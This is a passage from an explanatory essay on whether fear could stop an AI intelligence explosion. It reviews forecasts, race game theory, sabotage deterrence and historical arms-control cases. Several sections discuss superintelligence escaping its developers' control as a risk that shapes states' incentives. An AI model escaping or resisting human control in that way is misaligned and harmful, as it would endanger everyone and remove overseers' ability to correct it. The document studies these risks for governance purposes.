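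| Forethought, August 2025 | Software progress keeps accelerating, at least at first, after an initial jump in speed | About 60% | AI already does all AI research, and people don't pause it |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, before 2100 | 80% | None |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI has an impact comparable to the rise of humans, by 2040 | 11% | None |

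### What the forecasts assume

A system could meet Clark's description without starting an intelligence explosion. He argues that AI research is mostly methodical engineering, so even fairly uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than inventive ones. He doubts that AI can yet produce radically new ideas.

Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher", probably in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They moved the date earlier mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one they infer from that report. They are still unsure why their model was wrong, so the new date may be unreliable too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger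 Zvi Mowshowitz gives such a system a somewhat under 50 percent chance of arriving in 2027.

Several of these forecasts leave out the political half of Vinge's claim. The AI Futures Project says in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, and admits that it had previously been unclear about this. A high probability under that assumption is not evidence that governments would fail to stop the event.

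Forethought's paper gives two different estimates of about 60 percent. The one in the table is the chance that *r* starts above 1. The one described earlier is the chance that more than three years of progress will happen in one year. Either could happen without the other. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### The panel and the 2023 survey

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts give an 80 percent chance that this happens before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Multiplying their conditional forecasts by 80 percent gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the date by which they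 consider AGI as likely as not is later than 2050. Superforecasters give the same 80 percent and a median of 2047.

The scenario in the last row of the table is closest to the change Vinge predicted, which he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. Superforecasters gave it an 8.5 percent chance. However, the question is about the size of AI's impact, which could be enormous without an intelligence explosion.

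The survey closed six months before METR's report, and the survey's definition of AGI is stricter in some ways than the AI Futures Project's milestones. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years, so the two groups appear to disagree about how fast AI will advance as well as about definitions.

The exact wording of a forecast matters, though. The average expert in LEAP expected 23 percent of the panel to say that a "rapid" scenario best matched events. In 2025, some readers took this to mean a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out the difference in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute corrected its report.

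People also misread an older figure. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked about the intelligence-explosion argument. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that 53 percent of respondents thought an explosion at least 50 percent likely. The 53 percent is the share of respondents who held that view, not the probability of an explosion. Respondents were also judging a conditional scenario: if AI were already doing most research and development, whether the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

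The same survey shows how much the definition can change the answer. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the date when machines could take over every occupation at 2116. These forecasts are 69 years apart even though the two events are almost the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

### Multiplying the steps

A self-sustaining explosion by way of software requires at least three things: AI must fully automate AI research, the feedback must be strong enough, and progress must not hit an early ceiling. Clark's 60 percent can serve for the first, with the end of 2028 as the deadline, and Forethought's 60 percent for the second. For the third, take 80 percent purely as an illustration. Then

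0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288

Every step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only 29 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Forethought's estimate is conditional on full automation, but not on it happening by 2028. If AI took over research that early, this would suggest that AI is well suited to research, and so that the feedback is strong.

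Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, AI is well suited to AI research, and the three probabilities are 90, 90 and 95 percent. In the other it isn't, and they are 30, 30 and 65 percent. The averages are still 60, 60 and 80 percent. But the chance of all three steps happening is 77 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the second, which averages to 41 percent, well above the 29 percent we get by multiplying the averages. One step can also make another less likely. If full automation arrives only after software has already improved enormously, software has less left to improve before it reaches its limit.

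The result also depends on how an explosion is defined. Forethought's estimates of how much progress fits into a year already account for a ceiling, so they replace the last two steps of the calculation. Combined with Clark's 60 percent, they give a 36 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year and a 12 percent chance of more than ten. If there were a one-in-three chance that people would pause the work, the 36 percent would fall to 24 percent.

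None of this is a reliable forecast, because the chain leaves out explosions that start after 2028 or depend on chip production, and its second step is very uncertain. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical".

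### Companies and universities

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers for their reasons rather than for probability estimates. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

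Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that it is hard to train a system to produce field-changing ideas because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance.

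Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual.

Both sides had explanations for the gap. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched the arguments against rapid progress fail year after year. Company staff also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, while a PhD student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some of the gap exists because strong believers often leave universities for the companies. Agreement within a company is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their opinions independently.

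The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe, because Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts. They also used Claude, an Anthropic model, to classify people's positions for the charts that compare companies with universities.

The participants were divided over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured more transparency. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release systems that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use.

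Forecasters' incentives are another reason for caution. An AI company that needs investors benefits if they believe its systems will soon improve themselves, so Hastings-Woodhouse advises being sceptical of insiders' predictions. Clark has this incentive because of his position at Anthropic. Christiano's case is less simple because he argues for slowing down. The AI Futures Project also wants a slowdown, and early dates make its case more urgent. Academics can protect their careers by sounding sceptical. These incentives don't make the forecasts wrong, but they make a forecaster's reasons more important than their standing.

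### The record of earlier dates

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. Vinge's prediction could still come true by 2030, and it looks more plausible now than it did a few years ago, when some of today's boldest forecasters expected a much longer wait.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces two researchers' forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 by the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had moved later, to the end of 2030. Eli Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then later to 2035. In November 2026, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Revising a forecast as evidence arrives is sensible, but dates that move this far in both directions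 are much less precise than they look.

Newspapers made the record seem worse by confusing the most likely date with the median. *AI 2027* sets the takeoff in the year its authors thought most likely. Their medians, the years by which they gave it even odds, were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75 percent. By November, the group thought the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

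Expert panels have recently erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came about a year later.

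Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic, but it didn't across the industry, and thezvi (2026) counts the prediction as a clear miss in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Amodei also gives a 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

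A simple correction, such as adding ten years to every date, wouldn't fix these mistakes because they run in both directions. AI passed tests with clear answers sooner than forecasters expected, but widespread use came later than they expected. An intelligence explosion depends on research work, which falls somewhere between the two. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be checked soon. But if developers or governments slow AI down before then, the forecast's main assumption will fail and nobody will be able to judge its accuracy.

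## Why might fear not be enough to stop a race?

Several of the boldest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Vinge thought competition would defeat any attempt to stop it, and people still make this argument. The economics blogger Noah Smith quoted Vinge's passage on Noahpinion in November 2026 and agreed that a complete halt was impossible, but he thought sufficiently frightened people could slow AI down.

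The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, met the same objection. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The institute cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good objection to a ban in America alone, but not to a joint ban with China.

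Competition could defeat a joint ban in two ways. A state might do better by racing no matter what its rival does. Or it might prefer to hold back if its rival did too, but race because it expects its rival to. Vinge didn't distinguish between these cases, although trust can help only in the second.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more general reason to expect bans to fail, even without rivalry. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected capability still comes within reach, either by an indirect route or because better instruments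 and understanding make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. AI seems to fit this pattern. If chips keep getting cheaper, a small group may one day be able to afford a training run that only a large company can afford today, and a ban would have to restrain more people every year.

The condition concerns research in general, so a world that banned only AI research would still meet it. The conjecture therefore implies that such a ban would eventually fail, which supporters of a ban deny. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, either because some capability is too difficult ever to reach or because people could develop a technology but never do. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second possibility. The conjecture generalizes Vinge's expectation but adds little evidence for it.

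It also has no deadline, and Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. That distinction is less reassuring for AI than for most technologies, because a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe while its developers were still testing it.

### Dafoe on competition

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't explain why anyone would make the effort when most people want to stop. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation. Scholars have long argued about *technological determinism*, a family of views that say technology follows its own course and shapes society more than people's choices do. Scholars who study individual inventions closely tend to find people with competing ideas and no fixed outcome, while those who study centuries tend to find steady trends that nobody seems to control. Dafoe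 thinks both groups can be right at the scale they study.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Dafoe recalled an old reply to determinists, that technology merely opens the door, and answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, but must then adopt it or lose resources to that rival. Britain, for example, preferred local control and kept a system of local power stations until around the Second World War, when the cost became excessive and it moved towards a national grid. Dafoe's main example is Japan, which gave up firearms for about two centuries but could do so only while stronger powers left it alone.

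This pressure can arise without an actual war because companies and governments foresee what competition might do to them and change course in advance. A mistaken belief about a rival can therefore have the same effect as a real threat.

Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, so the pressure it creates may be weaker than it was. His theory also works best for technologies that quickly benefit their users, as most small steps in automation do. It applies less clearly to superintelligence. If the first state to build it would lose control and be ruined, building it would not help that state compete. But its rivals might have no chance to learn from the mistake, since the catastrophe could reach them too.

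### A race between two states

A simple game shows how much difference fear can make. Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a state, and losing to its rival is worth 10. If both hold back, each gets 60. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the machines, is worth 0 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

The table gives the average result for one of the states at two levels of danger. At the lower level, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one state races and 30 percent if both do. At the higher level, those chances are 50 and 60 percent.

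| What the two states do | Lower danger | Higher danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| This state races, its rival holds back | 80 | 50 |
| This state holds back, its rival races | 8 | 5 |
| Both race | 38.5 | 22 |

A state that races alone at the lower danger has an 80 percent chance of getting 100, so its expected payoff is 80. If both states race, each has a 70 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, in which case it can expect 55 (the average of 100 and 10). This gives each state an expected payoff of 38.5.

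At the lower danger, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 38.5 instead of 8 if the rival races. So both states race and get 38.5, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

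At the higher danger, each state does better by matching its rival. It gets 60 rather than 50 by holding back when its rival holds back, and 22 rather than 5 by racing when its rival races. Joint restraint and joint racing are now both stable, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. In this *trust dilemma*, the states are frightened enough to keep an agreement, but they may still end up racing.

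Which of the two happens depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 63 percent likely to do the same. If one state's win were worth 40 to the other state instead of 10, perhaps because the winner would share the benefits, the threshold would fall to 44 percent.

Verification can help even at the lower level of danger, where trust alone isn't enough. If both states agree to hold back and one secretly starts racing, its rival may find out early enough to join on equal terms. The cheater's payoff is then 38.5 instead of 80. When the chance of such early discovery is above about 48 percent, a state does better on average by keeping the agreement, so inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation.

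The game also treats a catastrophe as only slightly worse than a rival's win, and fear has more effect if a catastrophe is much worse. At the lower danger, once a catastrophe is worth less than −100, a state does better by holding back if its rival does too. Below −305, it does better by holding back even if its rival races, so fear alone would stop the race.

But that last result depends on the second racer adding to the danger. If a catastrophe is equally likely with one racer or two, a state whose rival is racing does better by joining, no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's might even think that joining makes everyone safer.

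Roussel and colleagues develop a more detailed game of this kind, in which one state may be ahead. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They find four possible situations:

- Both states pause because each fears catastrophe enough.
- Both race because each fears a rival's victory more. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would rather pause together than race, but each needs to trust the other.
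- The leader pauses and the state behind it races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last possibility can't arise in the simpler game, where the states are identical. It is a problem for anyone who hopes that the leading country can stop first and others will follow. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage or if states are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence. Recent successes in AI may therefore have made restraint harder by making superintelligence look more achievable, even though they also made it more frightening.

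Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence includes public letters from scientists and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows that many people are worried, but it reveals less about the leaders who would have to decide on a pause, and almost nothing about leaders in China.

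### Teams, enmity and information

States and companies in a race can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which no team can drop out but each chooses its level of safety.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the two-state game, a rival's win was worth a tenth as much as winning, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.9.

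The table applies the model's formulas to a case where µ is 2. Skill can then add at most 2 points to a team's score, while abandoning all precautions adds 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

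More enmity never lowers the risk, because teams will sacrifice more safety to stop a rival from winning. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

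More surprisingly, full information about the teams' capabilities is never safer in this model than complete ignorance. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If nobody knew who was ahead, the same team would have less reason to take such a risk. Full information can still be safer than partial information when teams are less hostile and skill matters little.

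This finding is about knowing rivals' capabilities, so it isn't direct evidence against verification. Learning that a rival is keeping an agreement is different from learning that it is three months behind, but the same inspection could reveal both. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, common aims and joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge.

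The model leaves out the option of not racing, which is the option that matters most to Vinge's claim. So it is better evidence about how dangerous a race would be than about whether one will happen.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

People who expect AI regulation to fail have often compared it with failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how the two cases differ. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison and concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than nuclear weapons, but would find it harder.

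States have more to gain from preventing an intelligence explosion than from preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A new nuclear power is a limited threat because other countries can deter it or rely on an ally's weapons. An intelligence explosion would put every state at risk, either from an accident or from whoever controlled the result. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the earlier pace, perhaps enough to disarm a rival that had nuclear weapons. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, with the help of extensive espionage.

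The risk of accident also differs. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. American leaders therefore never had to choose between a decisive weapon and a serious risk of destroying everyone, and the race for the bomb is poor evidence of how they would have chosen.

Shulman and Armstrong argued that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it brings large benefits long before it becomes dangerous, so restricting it early would be very unpopular. They also argued that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, whereas a bomb requires rare materials and specialised equipment. That difference has shrunk since 2011 because training a leading model now takes huge data centres. Their argument that violations would be harder to punish has held up better.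 States can usually impose sanctions on a country that breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might soon be too powerful to punish.

They thought countries might get round this if early AI systems gave some of them a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those countries could then use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else. But a country would have to win the first part of the race safely, and the others would have to accept its power. The chance to become the enforcer could give countries another reason to race.

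### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

A rival about to lose such a race would expect to lose its security permanently, so it might attack before the machines were ready. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories and hope the war stayed small. The racing state could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not know the stakes, which the argument rules out; did not know about the project, which is unlikely at the necessary scale; or believed they could win, in which case the race would be close and victory uncertain.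 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

The winner would face dangers too. A machine that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose too quickly for rivals to keep up, which is also when, in theory, the machine would be hardest to control. Even if the winner kept control of it, a few people would have unprecedented power at home, so a democracy that had raced to protect its political system could still lose it.

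Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed states face a trust dilemma, as in the higher-danger version of the game. Each state would prefer that they all hold back, and would race only if it expected others to race.

This is a strong argument against a government project to reach superintelligence first, but it depends on the advantage being decisive. A state that expects a large advantage short of military dominance has less reason to fear an attack and more reason to continue. The argument also doesn't apply to the ordinary steps in automation that Vinge's premise covers. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible partly because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference looks doubtful now that AI companies speed up their own research with the same kind of models they sell.

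### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States that can't trust each other might still be able to deter each other. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. A power could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. No power would start such a project, because each would expect its rivals to disable it.

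MAIM would use states' fear of each other to slow them all down. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, a state in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up, whereas mutual deterrence slows both. MAIM also requires less trust than a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like MAIM may be the default, citing past sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. The sabotage was one-sided in those cases, so they are weak evidence that two great powers could hold each other back.

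The threat also has to leave a state that races and fails worse off than if it had held back. In the lower-danger version of the game, suppose sabotage stops a lone racer half the time. If both states return to joint restraint after the sabotage succeeds, the racer averages 70, still more than the 60 it gets by holding back. Sabotage deters it only if a failed attempt leaves it with less than 40. The threatened damage would therefore have to do much more than set back the project, but more damaging threats also carry a greater risk of war.

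*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the system would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage what the other was doing. A software intelligence explosion would be hard to see from outside, so a rival could easily notice too late or attack a harmless project by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In a reply cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

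### What each side has to believe

These arguments often reach different conclusions because they start from different beliefs about control and winning.

| Position | Belief about control | Belief about winning | Belief about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The winner will probably keep control | Winning brings a large and lasting advantage | They will race anyway, or would cheat on an agreement |
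| Hold back jointly | A race would probably end in loss of control, or the loss would be far worse than defeat | Even the winner might gain little | They would also hold back, and others would discover cheating in time |
| Deter by sabotage | A rival's project is too dangerous to tolerate, whether or not its owner keeps control | A rival's win would be intolerable | They can see and damage each other's projects, and will avoid escalation |

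The belief that winning the race would be decisive encourages both racing and sabotage. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace, and that this prospect could lead rivals to threaten preemptive action. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, superintelligence might produce a weapon that overwhelms every defence, but comparisons with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how quickly the effects would appear. If the effects appeared slowly, rivals would have time to catch up, and losing the race would matter less.

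States can also disagree about the danger. Suppose one state accepts the lower estimates in the game and its rival accepts the higher ones. The less frightened state will race whatever its rival does. The more frightened state, if it knows this, will also race despite its greater fear, because by its own estimates racing brings 22 and holding back brings only 5. Shulman and Armstrong similarly expected that the powers with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk would be most likely to take the lead.

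Vinge imagined every government in deadly fear, the case in which a joint halt is most likely. But each government would have to know that the others were afraid too. A public statement would not prove much, because a state that planned to race could make the same statement to persuade its rivals to stop. A government would be more convincing if it let foreign inspectors into its data centres, since a state that planned to race would have much more to lose from inspection.

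## Has fear ever stopped a technology?

Vinge offered no historical evidence that fear fails to stop a technology, but his claim can be tested against many cases. For each one, it helps to ask what people feared, how useful the technology was to a rival, whether others could detect cheating, and what happened. It matters a great deal whether people feared the technology itself or a rival getting it first, because fear of a rival is a reason to hurry.

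### The nuclear race

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that extremely powerful uranium bombs had become conceivable and hinting that Germany might be working on them. The fear of a German bomb helped to launch the Manhattan Project. By 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, but American investigators did not establish this until late 1944. The project continued anyway, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign on grounds of conscience. The same fear also produced some restraint. Leo Szilard, who drafted much of Einstein's letter, worked with colleagues to withhold from journals nuclear findings that might help Germany.

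In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations authority would have run or supervised all dangerous nuclear work, inspected every country and punished violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the plan came to a vote, continued its nuclear programme and tested a bomb in August 1949.

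*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers usually conclude a rival won't think a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's lead. The Soviet Union would have had to stop work on a bomb while only the Americans knew how to build one. The review gives a more hopeful account of the period as a whole, because great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential Americans considered giving up their monopoly. A new technology may briefly make radical agreements thinkable, but the great powers didn't reach one in this case.

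The hydrogen bomb comes closest to the situation Vinge imagined. In October 1949, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it. Most of them warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. Two of the scientists, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought outsiders would probably detect a test even without inspectors. In January 1950, after his advisers told him the Soviet Union could build one too, President Truman ordered the work to continue. America tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

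Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. This supports Vinge's point that a ban in one country lets others get the technology first. But Truman never tried the joint pledge, so nobody knows whether it would have failed. All three episodes also involved the same family of weapons within eleven years, and two involved the same pair of rivals, so they provide much less evidence than three independent tests would.

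### Agreements that held in part

The United States and the Soviet Union did later restrict nuclear testing, but only where each could detect the other's tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations of early 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspectors on the ground. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from a distance, but not underground. The two countries then conducted more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty.

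The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, one of the public's main fears, but did little to slow weapons development. A comprehensive test ban followed in 1996. It never entered into force, yet North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked better than many people expected. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many predicted 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades. There are nine, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea left it. Some of the gap between prediction and outcome may exist because the predictions were too gloomy, not because the treaty worked. But inspections seem to have helped. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification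 and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had serious ones.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited how many countries have nuclear weapons, but the weapons continued to improve. Limiting the number of owners helped a lot in that case, because each new nuclear power adds to the danger, but it would help much less with a technology that could cause a catastrophe even if it had only one owner.

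The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail without inspections. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear ones. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned developing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

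Cheating was easy to hide because, as Daley notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Later talks on a verification system failed over ordinary disputes about trade secrets, export controls and defensive research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes these difficulties as a close parallel to those of verifying limits on AI.

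The case doesn't fully support either side of the argument. Vinge was right that someone else would continue, but the United States stopped anyway and did not reverse its decision even when it suspected cheating. It could do this because losing that race would not have hurt it much.

Scientists imposed the next restriction on themselves. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience reduced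 the fear. By 1982, insulin from genetically altered bacteria was on the market.

Asilomar therefore delayed some experiments by months and others by years, which was all its organisers wanted. It worked in a small field that depended on public grants, before companies had much money at stake. Meanwhile, the Soviet government was organising a secret programme that would apply the same methods to weapons.

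### Restraint that lasted

When researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected a cloned child to follow soon. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, and the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, though some countries, including the United States, have no specific national ban. No birth of a cloned person has been confirmed. Fear for the children's health and revulsion at the idea explain part of this. But demand was also small, and a government would gain nothing from a clone for about twenty years, so countries gave up very little by holding back.

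Heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that later generations can inherit, is a harder test because it might bring large benefits. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made such editing a specific crime. By 2025, no other scientist had announced the birth of an edited child, although private companies had begun to fund research towards that goal.

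He Jiankui's experiment showed that a ban can stop almost everyone even if one determined person breaks it. China imprisoned him, though it could have treated him as a pioneer who had put the country ahead. That counts against the assumption that a rival state will always protect whoever breaks the rules.

The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals is the best example of restraint on a technology with large commercial value. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974, chemists warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every country has since joined, and they have ended almost all production of the chemicals the treaty first targeted.

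The protocol dealt with the "someone else" in Vinge's argument by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't refuse to sign and then take over the market. A fund helped poorer countries switch, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen unexpectedly. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

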